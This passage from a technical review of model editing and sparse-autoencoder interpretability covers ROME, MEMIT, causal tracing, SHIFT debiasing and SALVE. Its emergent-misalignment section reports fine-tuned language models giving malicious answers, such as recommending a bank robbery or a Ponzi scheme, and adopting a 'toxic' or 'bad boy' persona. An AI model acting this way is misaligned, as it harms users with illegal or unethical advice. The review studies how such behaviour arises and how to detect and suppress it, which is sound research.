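| MEMIT, with $C_0 = C$ | (−0.05, 1) | (0.89, 0) | (−0.95, 1) |
| AlphaEdit, without its regularisation term | (−1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) |

Three of the edits meet the target exactly but differ in everything else. AlphaEdit protects the common key completely but has the largest error on the rare key.

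Real models have the same problem. Liu, Liu and Li (2026) point out in *BetaEdit* that the keys usually use every direction to some extent, so AlphaEdit has to treat small values as zero. Over 2,000 edits to Llama 3, the resulting disturbance to preserved keys grew steadily and was often larger than MEMIT's. AlphaEdit still performed much better overall in Fang and colleagues' tests. After 2,000 edits, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits succeeded, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. On questions about similar subjects that should not have changed, the score fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit and to 51.6% with MEMIT. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's success rates, but found that its advantage was uneven across newer models and that its performance degraded after about 5,000 edits.

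### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues regarded ROME's success as confirmation of causal tracing. They tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts to insert. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer became more probable than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, the correct answer remained more probable than the new one in 75.4% of cases, close to the unedited model's 78.1%. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject's name and in middle layers, roughly where tracing had found the largest average effects.

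Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact, because an average over many facts can hide a mismatch on each one. They used 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For many of them, tracing pointed to layers, such as 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. ROME still achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, its default, and more than 96% at every other layer they tested except the last. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and the success of its edit was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers.

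Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in edit success could be explained by the choice of layer and the tracing effect. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance for ROME, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. This comparison somewhat disadvantages tracing, because ROME's scores were so high at most layers that little variation was left to explain. But the result held for other tasks and methods. Besides inserting false facts, they tried erasing a fact, strengthening it, making the model give the answer it gave under noise, and making it give the correct answer despite the noise. They used ROME, MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and causal tracing explained at most an additional 3.2%. Tracing added little even for the task most similar to it, getting the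 correct answer from a noisy prompt.

A successful edit at a layer therefore does not show that the model stored the fact there. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that builds up in others. Tracing may still be right about where activations carry a fact, and localisation may still be useful for some purposes. For example, tracing drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, which is a better place to edit than other tokens. The study covers only short factual prompts and two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

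*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same weakness in a case that had passed a control test. Earlier work had used probes to choose 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads, the separate units that make up its attention layers, and steered them to make its answers more truthful. Wang and Veitch repeated this with Alpaca-7B and compared the chosen heads with random sets of 16. The chosen heads did far better, but perhaps not because they encoded truthfulness. The steering directions came from the same activations as the probes, so they may have been poor directions for the random heads.

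They therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set. The random heads now did about as well as the chosen ones, and both were about as good as fine-tuning across all the attention layers. Of 24 heads that they picked at random and edited one at a time, five matched the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had scored well on the probes. A random control is therefore fair only if the edit suits the random site as well as it suits the chosen one.

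### Overriding a fact without erasing it

*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) examines what a ROME edit does inside the model. The researchers trained a single mask to restore the original answers by setting a small share of the edited layer's weights to zero. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on others. In GPT-2 XL, removing 10% of the layer's weights made the original answer more probable again for 82% of the unseen ROME edits. Across three models and both ROME and MEMIT, the figure ranged from 68% to 82%. The mask worked for facts it had not been trained on, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answers itself, and the models must still have held most of the old facts.

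The edits worked by sending an unusually strong signal to later attention layers, which gave it too much weight. GPT-2 XL assigned the answer an average probability of 0.045 for the original facts and 0.866 for the inserted ones. When Holmov and colleagues applied the mask during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They argue that this is why edits often fail to spread to related facts. A model that names Lyon as the capital of France after an edit may still answer other questions as if the capital were Paris.

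*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which an edited fact appears at an earlier layer than the original. The paper interprets each layer's activation as a prediction of the next token. For the prompt "Elon Musk was born in", a token related to South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was already the top token at layer 24. This is only one fact, but it is consistent with the edit bypassing the model's usual recall process.

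### When the location does matter

Guo, Syed and colleagues (*Mechanistic Unlearning*, 2024) replied to Hase and colleagues that the usefulness of localisation depends on what it locates. They agreed that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to editing, because it favours components that extract a fact and format it as an answer. They looked for the earlier layers that add the fact to the subject's activation, for example by finding where probes for an athlete's sport quickly become accurate. They then fine-tuned only those layers to change the sport the model associates with each of 16 or 64 athletes, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

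The advantage appeared when they changed the questions to multiple choice. These edits then produced the new answer more often than edits at other locations, by over 40 percentage points. They were also harder to undo. After retraining on the true sports of half the athletes, the models recovered only about 20% of the supposedly forgotten facts about the other half, compared with as much as 63% when causal tracing had chosen the components. This is good evidence that location can affect how thoroughly an edit works, even if edits at many locations can change the answer to one prompt. However, the retraining result comes from a single task, because the others were too easy or too hard to relearn for a useful comparison.

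Ordinary models do not come with a record of where their facts are stored, so *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) trained language models in which those locations were known. The training data included the personal details of 1,200 invented people, split into six groups. Most of each model's weights were available to store these details, but each group's data could change only its own 5% of them. Leading methods for unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model, stopped the models from giving the details but mostly changed the wrong weights, and attacks could then bring the details back. A simple method that was given the locations of the right weights removed the details much more robustly. However, the locations in these models are exact by design, which may not be true of facts that a model learned in the ordinary way. *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*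 (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found no fixed set of parameters that unlearning has to change to work.

Tracing is also more useful in some models than in others. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared average tracing effects with edit success across layers in two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. The correlation was 0.98 in one and 0.33 in the other. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) looked for a measurement that took little compute and could predict, before training, whether a localised edit would correct an AI agent's failures better than training the agent to imitate corrections. None of the measurements it tried could do this across five families of models.

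### What an interpretable control would need

Other common ways of changing a network also lack a control for a single named concept. Ablating a neuron gives precise control over one number, but that number may represent several unrelated things, such as clock faces and birds. Choosing neurons by their estimated effect on a fact does not reliably solve this problem. Meng, Bau and colleagues tested one such method, Knowledge Neurons, on GPT-2 XL. The new answer was more probable than the old one in 28.7% of cases after editing, compared with 22.2% without an edit.

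Fine-tuning changes weights in whatever way makes the training examples more likely. A researcher may choose those examples to illustrate a concept, but the resulting changes don't separate that concept from everything else the examples share. In the same test, fine-tuning one layer inserted every new fact, but the share of similar subjects for which the correct answer was more likely than the inserted one fell from 78.1% to 40.4%.

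The directions in a low-rank adapter have no stated meaning, although the adapter looks more like an interpretable control. In its simplest form, it adds $b\,a^{\top}$ to a weight matrix, so an input $x$ produces an extra output $(a \cdot x)\,b$. The adapter responds to the input along $a$, adds output along $b$, and has a strength that a researcher can adjust. But training chooses $a$ and $b$ only to reduce a loss. A researcher could propose a meaning for either direction afterwards, but would have to test that hypothesis, just as with the name of an SAE latent. ROME also has an adjustable strength. Applying half of the simplified update in the example moves the output for $(1,1)$ to $(0,1)$, halfway to the target, but doesn't show what either direction represents.

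To test a hypothesis with a control, researchers need to state what the control represents before the edit, specifically enough to predict which inputs the edit should affect. If a direction supposedly stands for "located in Seattle", changing it should affect the model's outputs about other Seattle landmarks as well as the Space Needle. Researchers also need to be able to vary the control's strength by degrees, so that they can check whether behaviour changes steadily and see where the edit begins to cause general damage.

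The control must also have a predicted effect on inputs that were not used to build it. ROME's target does not count, because the search for $v_*$ was designed to produce it. A prediction that the Seattle direction also affects the model's answers about local weather would be informative because it could be wrong.

Finally, off-target effects have to be measurable, which depends on testing the right facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues first checked for damage with randomly chosen unrelated facts. Every editing method scored between 23% and 25%, about the same as the unedited model. On CounterFact, which tests facts about similar subjects, the scores ranged from 5.5% to 75.4%. Some of the damage may also depend on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. Models in which different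 kinds of knowledge were more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain.

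## Switching features off to test what a model relies on

SAE latents meet at least two of these requirements. A person can say what a latent represents before editing it, and can then change its strength by degrees. But researchers still have to choose which latents to test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated the effect of every latent on a chosen behaviour and kept the few with large effects. They then used the method to stop a profession classifier from relying on gender.

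A circuit is the part of a network responsible for one behaviour, drawn as a graph. Its nodes are components, and its edges show which components affect which others. Earlier circuits mostly had attention heads or whole feed-forward layers as nodes. These components often do several unrelated jobs, so the graph showed where a computation happened but not much about what the computation was. In a sparse feature circuit, most of the nodes are SAE latents.

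### Estimating the effect of every latent

Marks and colleagues first tried the method on subject–verb agreement, in Gemma-2-2B and in Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. They used pairs of inputs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The teacher" (the clean input) and "The teachers" (the patch input). A single number measures the behaviour:

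$$m = \log P(\text{are}) - \log P(\text{is})$$

It rises as the model's preference shifts towards "are". The two inputs differ only in grammatical number, so any difference between their activations comes from that.

In Pythia, each layer has three SAEs: one for the attention output, one for the feed-forward output, and one for the residual stream, the running activation to which both parts add their results. The next step replaces each of these activations with its SAE's reconstruction plus the SAE's error. The model's output stays the same, but researchers can now alter each latent's strength $f$ separately. A latent's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when researchers run the model on the clean input but change the latent's strength from $f_{\text{clean}}$, its value on that input, to $f_{\text{patch}}$, its value on the patch input.

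Measuring this exactly takes a separate run for each latent, and Pythia's SAEs alone contain more than 600,000. Attribution patching replaces those runs with a gradient:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{atp}}(f) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\bigg|_{f_{\text{clean}}} (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward passes supply the clean and patch values of every latent, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients.

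Like Guo and colleagues' attribution, this estimate can fail when the change is large. Suppose that a latent is 0 on the clean input and 2 on the patch input, and that $m = f^2$. The true effect is 4, but the slope at 0 is zero, so attribution patching predicts no effect. Integrated gradients averages the slope over several points between the two values:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{ig}}(f) = (f_{\text{patch}} - f_{\text{clean}})\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f}\bigg|_{\alpha f_{\text{clean}} + (1-\alpha) f_{\text{patch}}}$$

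Marks and colleagues used $N = 10$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 0.9. In the example, the ten points are 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2, so the average slope is 2.2 and the estimate is 4.4. The estimate is slightly too high because the points include the patch value but not the clean one.

Integrated gradients takes more computation than attribution patching because it needs several gradients and has to treat successive layers separately. When Marks and colleagues checked both estimates against real interventions, attribution patching was accurate for most latents but underestimated effects in the first feed-forward layer and the early residual stream. Integrated gradients was much more accurate there, so they used it for their experiments.

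### Nodes, edges and errors

A latent's score is its average estimated effect over all the pairs. The circuit includes every latent whose score has an absolute value above a threshold $T_N$, including latents that push the model towards the wrong verb. Lowering the threshold produces a larger circuit, which accounts for more of the behaviour but takes longer to read.

When all the sentences follow one template, Marks and colleagues treat the same latent at two word positions as two nodes. Positions don't line up across ordinary text, so they add up each latent's effects over all positions instead. Ordinary text also has no naturally paired sentence to patch activations from, so they estimate the effect of setting the latent to zero.

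An edge from an upstream node $u$ to a downstream node $d$ estimates how much $u$ affects the behaviour by changing $d$ directly:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}}(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\;\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\bigg|_{\text{nodes between them fixed}} (u_{\text{patch}} - u_{\text{clean}})$$

For example, $u$ might respond to plural nouns and $d$ might promote plural verbs. If patching raises $u$ by 2, each unit of $u$ raises $d$ by 0.5, and each unit of $d$ raises $m$ by 0.3, then the edge has a weight of $2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.3$. Fixing the nodes in between excludes any influence that travels through a third node, which has its own edges. A second threshold, $T_E$, removes weak edges.

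Pythia's SAEs captured between 83% and 99% of the variance in the activations, depending on the component, and the model may use what they missed. Marks and colleagues therefore treat the errors as nodes too, calculating an indirect effect for each error vector and adding the vector to the circuit if its effect is large enough. Error nodes cannot be interpreted, but they show how much of the behaviour the latents leave unexplained. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues noted that errors accounted for less of the total effect in circuits built with better SAEs.

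### How much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

To test a circuit $C$, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure the behaviour again. They define faithfulness as

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

where $m(M)$ is the average result for the whole model and $m(\emptyset)$ is the result with every node at its average. If the whole model scores 5, the empty circuit 1 and the circuit 4, faithfulness is 0.75. Completeness is the same score for everything outside the circuit, so the ideal value is 0. A high score would mean that the model can still do the task without the circuit, perhaps by another route.

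The test used sentence pairs that had not been used to find the circuits. These included simple sentences, sentences with the subject inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"), and sentences with a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like") or a prepositional phrase ("The secretaries near the cars") between the subject and its verb. The test excluded the first third of each circuit because early latents often respond to particular words, and the new sentences contained different words.

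When Marks and colleagues built circuits from latents, about 100 nodes accounted for most of Pythia's performance and about 500 for most of Gemma's. Circuits built from neurons needed around 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half. This comparison makes the latents look better than they are, because their circuits also contain error nodes, each of which is a whole vector rather than a single number. Removing the residual stream's error nodes severely reduced faithfulness, while removing those of the attention and feed-forward parts reduced it less.

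The completeness results are less open to this objection. Ablating a few nodes eliminated the models' performance, even when every error term stayed in place. Achieving the same effect with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The latents were also easier to interpret than neurons. Raters recruited from an online community of machine learning researchers gave randomly chosen latents an interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6. The 30 latents with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause scored 62.3.

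Marks and colleagues used smaller circuits, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, so that they could interpret them by hand. In a sentence such as "The girls that the teacher sees", some latents detect that "girls" is plural, and others detect where the relative clause begins and ends. Attention then carries the subject's number to the end of the clause, where further latents promote "have" over "has". Gemma also has latents that stay active throughout a plural noun phrase. Over 85% of the latents in these circuits also appeared in the circuits for prepositional phrases, which suggests that the models treat the two structures similarly.

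However, both small circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the part that people read and named accounts for about a fifth of the performance. Faithfulness ordinarily means that an explanation matches the computation, but this measure only tests whether a set of nodes is enough to produce the behaviour, not whether each node's name is right. Stricter tests such as causal scrubbing also check the explanation's claims about each part.

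### A classifier that learned gender along with profession

Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming (SHIFT) tests those names. Researchers find a classifier's feature circuit, inspect each latent in it, and ablate those that seem irrelevant to the task. They can then retrain the classifier on the original data to recover any lost performance.

Marks and colleagues applied this to Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. They trained classifiers only on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. Each classifier was Pythia or Gemma with a new linear layer on top, and they trained only the new layer. Its input was the activations of one layer of the language model, averaged over the whole text.

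The researchers then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. A classifier that used only profession would get every profession right and match gender 50% of the time. One that used only gender would do the reverse.

The circuit contained 67 latents for the Pythia classifier and 46 for the Gemma classifier. Marks and colleagues read the texts on which each latent was most active and the tokens it promoted, and judged 55 of the Pythia latents and 43 of the Gemma latents irrelevant to profession. One of the rejected Pythia latents responded to female-related words in biographies of women and promoted words such as "husband" and "née". They kept a latent that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse). Then they set the rejected latents to zero. None of these steps used the labels of the balanced set.

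The hypothesis is that the classifier relies on gender through the rejected latents, and that the rest of the model carries enough information about profession. If so, ablating these latents should lower the match with gender towards 50% and raise accuracy on profession. If the match with gender had stayed high, the researchers would have misread the latents or missed another route for gender information, such as the error terms or backup components that take over after an ablation. If accuracy on profession had fallen to 50% and stayed there after retraining, the supposed gender latents would also have carried the information about profession. The hypothesis would also have failed if ablating random latents had worked just as well.

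| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 67.7% | 87.4% | 81.9% | 24.4% | 18.2% |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8% | 67.3% | 87.5% | 82.3% | 24.4% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 76.0% | 54.0% | 51.5% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 95.0% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 89.0% | 92.9% |
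| Latents chosen using balanced labels | 88.5% | 80.8% | 54.3% | 53.7% | 62.9% | 56.7% |
| Neurons chosen using balanced labels | 75.5% | 65.1% | 73.2% | 84.3% | 41.5% | 5.6% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 90.2% | 60.1% | 50.1% | 67.7% | 86.7% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 95.0% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 91.9% | 93.1% |

The worst group is whichever of the four has the lowest accuracy on profession. Because the groups are equal in size, we can use a classifier's overall accuracy on profession and gender to calculate its accuracy on people who fit the training pattern and people who break it. The original Pythia classifier correctly identified the profession of about 99% of male professors and female nurses, who fit the pattern, but only about a quarter of female professors and male nurses, who break it. After SHIFT, these figures were just over 92% and 84%.

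Gemma's result was more mixed. Ablation removed nearly all of the reliance on gender, but accuracy on male professors and female nurses fell from almost 100% to about 77%. One explanation is that the linear layer's weights had been fitted to activations that included the gender latents. Retraining the layer raised Gemma's overall accuracy to 95.0%, which supports this explanation because it shows that the information about profession was still there after ablation.

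Retraining tested the hypothesis a second time, because it used the original biographies, in which gender still predicted the label perfectly. If gender had remained easy to read from the activations, retraining could have restored the classifier's reliance on it. Instead, the share of predictions that matched gender stayed at about 52% in both models.

The random control is of limited use because most latents are inactive on most text, so ablating 55 random ones may barely change the activations, and the control does not match the size of the real edit. But general damage is unlikely to explain the result, because it would not raise accuracy on profession by 27 percentage points. A better check on the human judgements is to compare them with using the balanced labels to choose the latents that most affect how well the classifier predicts gender. On Pythia, the latents that people chose by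 reading did as well overall as this set and better on the worst group, but on Gemma they did slightly worse.

Switching off neurons worked much worse, even when the balanced labels guided the choice of neurons, because the neurons most involved in gender were also useful for profession. Marks and colleagues could not apply SHIFT to neurons because they could interpret almost none of them.

The concept bottleneck is a stronger alternative to SHIFT. It classifies each biography only by how similar its activation is to those of 20 chosen words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On Gemma, it far outperformed SHIFT without retraining, though it did not outperform SHIFT with retraining. But someone has to list the relevant concepts in advance, while SHIFT only requires people to recognise irrelevant ones when they see them.

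This is strong evidence that the classifiers relied on gender mostly through the rejected latents, but the case was an easy one. Gender is simple to recognise in a latent's top examples, and the researchers knew what to expect because they had built the bias in. For Gemma, they picked the layer at which the original classifier generalised worst, to leave the most room for improvement. They also left out latents active mainly on the start-of-text token, which can have large effects but are hard to interpret. A less obvious bias, or one spread over latents that people cannot name, would be a harder test.

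### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment. The training data did not obviously call for this change, whereas the bias that SHIFT deals with was visible in the training data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment.

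Wang and colleagues at OpenAI produced the same effect with bad advice. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with wrong answers in one of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Training on correct advice had no such effect. To measure misalignment, they asked each model 44 questions and had another model grade the answers for malicious intent or for promoting illegal or unethical acts.

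They also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer and no example to copy. Because so little information can bring out a misaligned character, that character may already exist in the model. Some of the reasoning models trained this way described themselves in their written reasoning as having a "bad boy" persona.

The proposed mechanism is that a model learns many characters from its original training text, including villains and people who give bad advice as a joke. Fine-tuning amplifies one of these characters because that makes the wrong answers in the fine-tuning data more probable. The model then also shows the character's other habits, including those unrelated to cars.

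### Finding and steering the persona latents

To look for these characters, Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, before any of the training that turns the model into an assistant. They then used it to compare models before and after fine-tuning, in a procedure called model diffing:

1. They ran both models on the 44 questions and ranked the latents by how much their average strength had increased. The ranking averaged over nine models trained on obviously wrong advice or insecure code.
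2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 latents, at every token.
3. They kept the latents that caused the most misalignment at a strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and checked whether subtracting the same directions made the misaligned models behave better.
4. They interpreted the latents that passed, using the texts on which each was most active.

Ten latents remained. The strongest, number 10 in the ranking, was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations with chatbots, it was most active on jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those in which the user asks the model to play a character. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Several others responded to sarcasm, including one that responded to long passages of deliberately bad advice.

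Steering the original GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it answer like a comically evil character. Steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. The other nine latents could also induce and suppress misalignment, to varying degrees, across models trained on different kinds of bad advice.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in four open-weight models from other developers and found similar latents. Steering a single latent made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and returned misaligned models to nearly their original rates of such answers. The researchers also searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these latents and found stories about villains and domination.

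### Whether the behaviour normally comes from the latent

Steering the original model shows that a latent's direction can cause misalignment, but not that fine-tuning caused misalignment in the same way. Similarly, making the classifier label a golf ball as a church does not show how it recognises churches.

Subtracting the direction from a misaligned model comes closer to testing whether the model relies on the latent, but it is not an ablation. If the latent has a strength of 1 and the researchers subtract 5 units of its direction, they remove the latent's contribution and also push the activation 4 units the other way. That extra push might cause any improvement in behaviour. A more direct test would return the latent to the strength it had in the original model on the same text and change nothing else.

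*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, OpenAI's follow-up post from December 2025, examines the latents whose strength fell most during fine-tuning. The one that fell furthest is most active on the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with under 1% of answers incoherent. But many of the best latents for restoring good behaviour caused little misalignment when the researchers subtracted them from the original model. Adding a latent back can therefore remove a behaviour even if losing that latent is not enough to cause it. The post describes these latents as protective and the persona latents as active drivers.

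Other results from Wang and colleagues support a role for the toxic persona latent but suggest that it is not the only source of misalignment. Among models fine-tuned on synthetic advice and code, the increase in this latent's strength perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. However, steering with any single latent did not produce the same mix of bad behaviours as any of the misaligned models showed. For example, steering with the toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents did cause factual errors.

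The latent can also become more active while the misalignment score stays at zero, as happened when only 5% of the fine-tuning answers were bad. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, since the score did rise with larger shares of bad data. Conversely, fine-tuning GPT-4o on some datasets written by people made it somewhat incoherent and led to answers that the grader counted as misaligned, yet the latent was not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different effect. A high misalignment score alone is therefore not enough to identify which latents produced it.

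### Latents that could cause an answer and latents that did

Choosing latents by how much their strength rose has another weakness, because the latents that rose most may not affect behaviour. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) instead estimated how much each latent contributed to particular answers. They used a GPT model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one acceptable answer to the same prompt.

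For an activation $a$ at one token of the prompt, they estimate the contribution of latent $i$ as

$$\delta_i = -(g \cdot d_i)\,\big((a - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

$\bar{a}$ is the average activation over a wide range of prompts, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss, which is high when the answer is improbable. The formula is attribution patching with the average as the reference value. A positive $\delta_i$ means moving the activation back to its average along $d_i$ would make the answer less probable. They average $\delta_i$ over the prompt, then subtract the same average for the acceptable answer, which largely cancels out whatever the two answers have in common.

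In the formula, $g \cdot d_i$ measures how strongly a latent could affect the answer, and the other factor measures how far the activation along the latent's direction is from its average on this prompt. Suppose that $g \cdot d_i$ is $-3$ for one latent, but the activation along its direction is at its average. Steering with this latent would make the bad answer much more probable, yet $\delta_i$ is zero. For another latent, $g \cdot d_i$ is only $-1$, but the activation is 2 units above average, so $\delta_i$ is 2. The first latent therefore ranks higher by gradient but lower by attribution.

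Dupre la Tour and Mossing then steered with the top 100 latents from each method. More of the latents chosen by attribution changed how often the models gave misaligned answers, and the average change was larger. They found the same in a second model, which sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs. As with Guo and colleagues' attribution, this is unsurprising, because the method selects latents for their estimated effects. Their check also used steering, so it confirmed that the latents can change the behaviour, but the evidence that they caused the original answers is still a linear estimate.

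The same latent had the largest effect of all the candidates in both experiments, increasing misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. It responds to heated political argument, and steering with it produced violent and extreme language. The two problems could share a cause. But a strong push towards provocative language may simply make many kinds of answer worse, in which case the result would be weaker evidence of why either model went wrong.

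Both studies at OpenAI also started from models that were already misaligned, and looked for directions associated with the change. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) instead extracts a set of persona directions before any fine-tuning. The paper argues that this distinguishes a cause that existed beforehand from a description fitted afterwards. It also tests whether the persona directions can produce misalignment and whether misalignment depends on them, comparing them in both tests with random sets of directions spanning the same number of dimensions.

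## Editing a classifier's last layer through a discovered feature

The gender and persona experiments changed activations while the language models ran, but left the models' own weights alone. SALVE, the method behind the church and golf ball example, uses an SAE to make a lasting weight edit. Flovik describes it as a pipeline with discover, validate and control stages. The SAE produces candidate features, pictures of what they respond to help a person name them, and an edit to the classifier's last layer tests what they do.

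### Finding and naming the latents

Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, on the ten classes of the Imagenette dataset. ViT-B/16 cuts an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and treats each patch as a token. The SAE for ResNet-18 took as input the 512 numbers that enter the last layer, and the SAE for ViT-B/16 took the 768 numbers at a special token that summarises the whole image.

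These SAEs are simpler than the usual kind because their encoder has no ReLU. Each latent is a weighted sum of the activation's values plus a constant, and it can be negative. Without a ReLU, the encoder cannot zero out the small, spurious signals that overlapping features cause in one another. It is therefore poorly suited to networks with more features than neurons, though it did well enough with ten classes.

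To link latents to classes, Flovik averaged each latent's strength over the images of each class:

$$\mu_k = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{n \in C_k} f^{(n)}$$

Here $C_k$ is the set of images in class $k$ and $f^{(n)}$ lists the latents' strengths on image $n$. One latent typically stood out for each class, and Flovik calls it the class's dominant feature. Weaker latents often seemed to represent details that several classes share.

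Flovik then used two kinds of picture to work out what a latent responds to. Activation maximisation starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image $I$ to increase

$$\phi_l(I) - \lambda_{2}\lVert I\rVert_2^2 - \lambda_{TV}\,TV(I)$$

where $\phi_l$ is the strength of latent $l$ and $TV$ adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Without the two penalties, the procedure could raise the latent with extreme pixel values or fine noise that nobody could recognise. It also shifts, rotates and rescales the image slightly at every step, so that only patterns that survive these changes remain. For the golf ball latent, round shapes appeared first, followed by the texture of a golf ball.

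The other picture is a heat map called Grad-FAM, for Gradient-weighted Feature Activation Mapping. It adapts Grad-CAM, the method that produced the heat map of the church. A convolutional layer outputs many channels, each a small grid of numbers laid over the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel by how steeply a class's logit rises with it, and Grad-FAM replaces the logit with a latent's strength:

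$$\beta_k^l = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial \phi_l}{\partial F_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^l = \Big|\sum_k \beta_k^l F^k\Big|$$

$F^k$ is channel $k$, $P$ is the number of cells in its grid, and $L^l$ is the heat map. On the photograph with both objects, the dominant latent's map covered the church building. Another latent responded to the golf ball, and a third to the tower.

In ResNet-18, Grad-FAM can be more exact than most heat maps because only an average and a weighted sum separate the last convolutional grid from the SAE's latents. If the map uses that grid, its cell values add up to the latent's strength, apart from a constant, until the formula takes their absolute values. The final map accurately shows which cells the strength came from, but not whether each cell raised or lowered it, because the absolute values drop the sign.

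It still doesn't show whether "tower" is the right name. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, class a name based only on selected examples as weak evidence. They ask for tests on unseen examples, including ones that resemble the concept but lack it. For the tower latent, such examples could be photographs of chimneys and tall trees.

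### Turning down neurons

SALVE's edit uses only the latent's decoder direction. If $c_j$ is the direction's value at neuron $j$, the edit changes the weight from neuron $j$ to class $i$ as follows:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max\big(0,\ 1 \pm \alpha|c_j|\big)$$

The minus sign suppresses the feature, the plus sign enhances it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Suppression shrinks the weights fastest for the neurons that the direction uses most. A weight reaches zero at $\alpha = 1/|c_j|$, and the maximum keeps it from changing sign for larger $\alpha$.

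The multiplier depends on the neuron but not on the class, so the edit has the same effect as scaling down the neurons' activations and leaving the weights unchanged. This can change every class's logit. For suppression of the church feature to affect mainly the church class, the feature must use neurons that matter more to that class than to others.

The activation never passes through the SAE, so there is no reconstruction error to add back, as there was for Stevens and colleagues.

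### The critical threshold

Flovik also wanted to measure how heavily each class relies on its dominant feature. The critical threshold, $\alpha_{\text{crit}}$, is the strength of suppression at which the class's logit falls to zero, leaving out the constant $b_i$. For an image with activation $x$, the edited logit is

$$z'_i(\alpha) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,\max(0,\ 1-\alpha|c_j|)\,x_j$$

Until some weight reaches zero, the maximum has no effect, and the formula becomes a straight line:

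$$z'_i(\alpha) = z_i - \alpha R_i, \qquad z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}x_j, \qquad R_i = \sum_j |c_j|\,w_{ij}x_j$$

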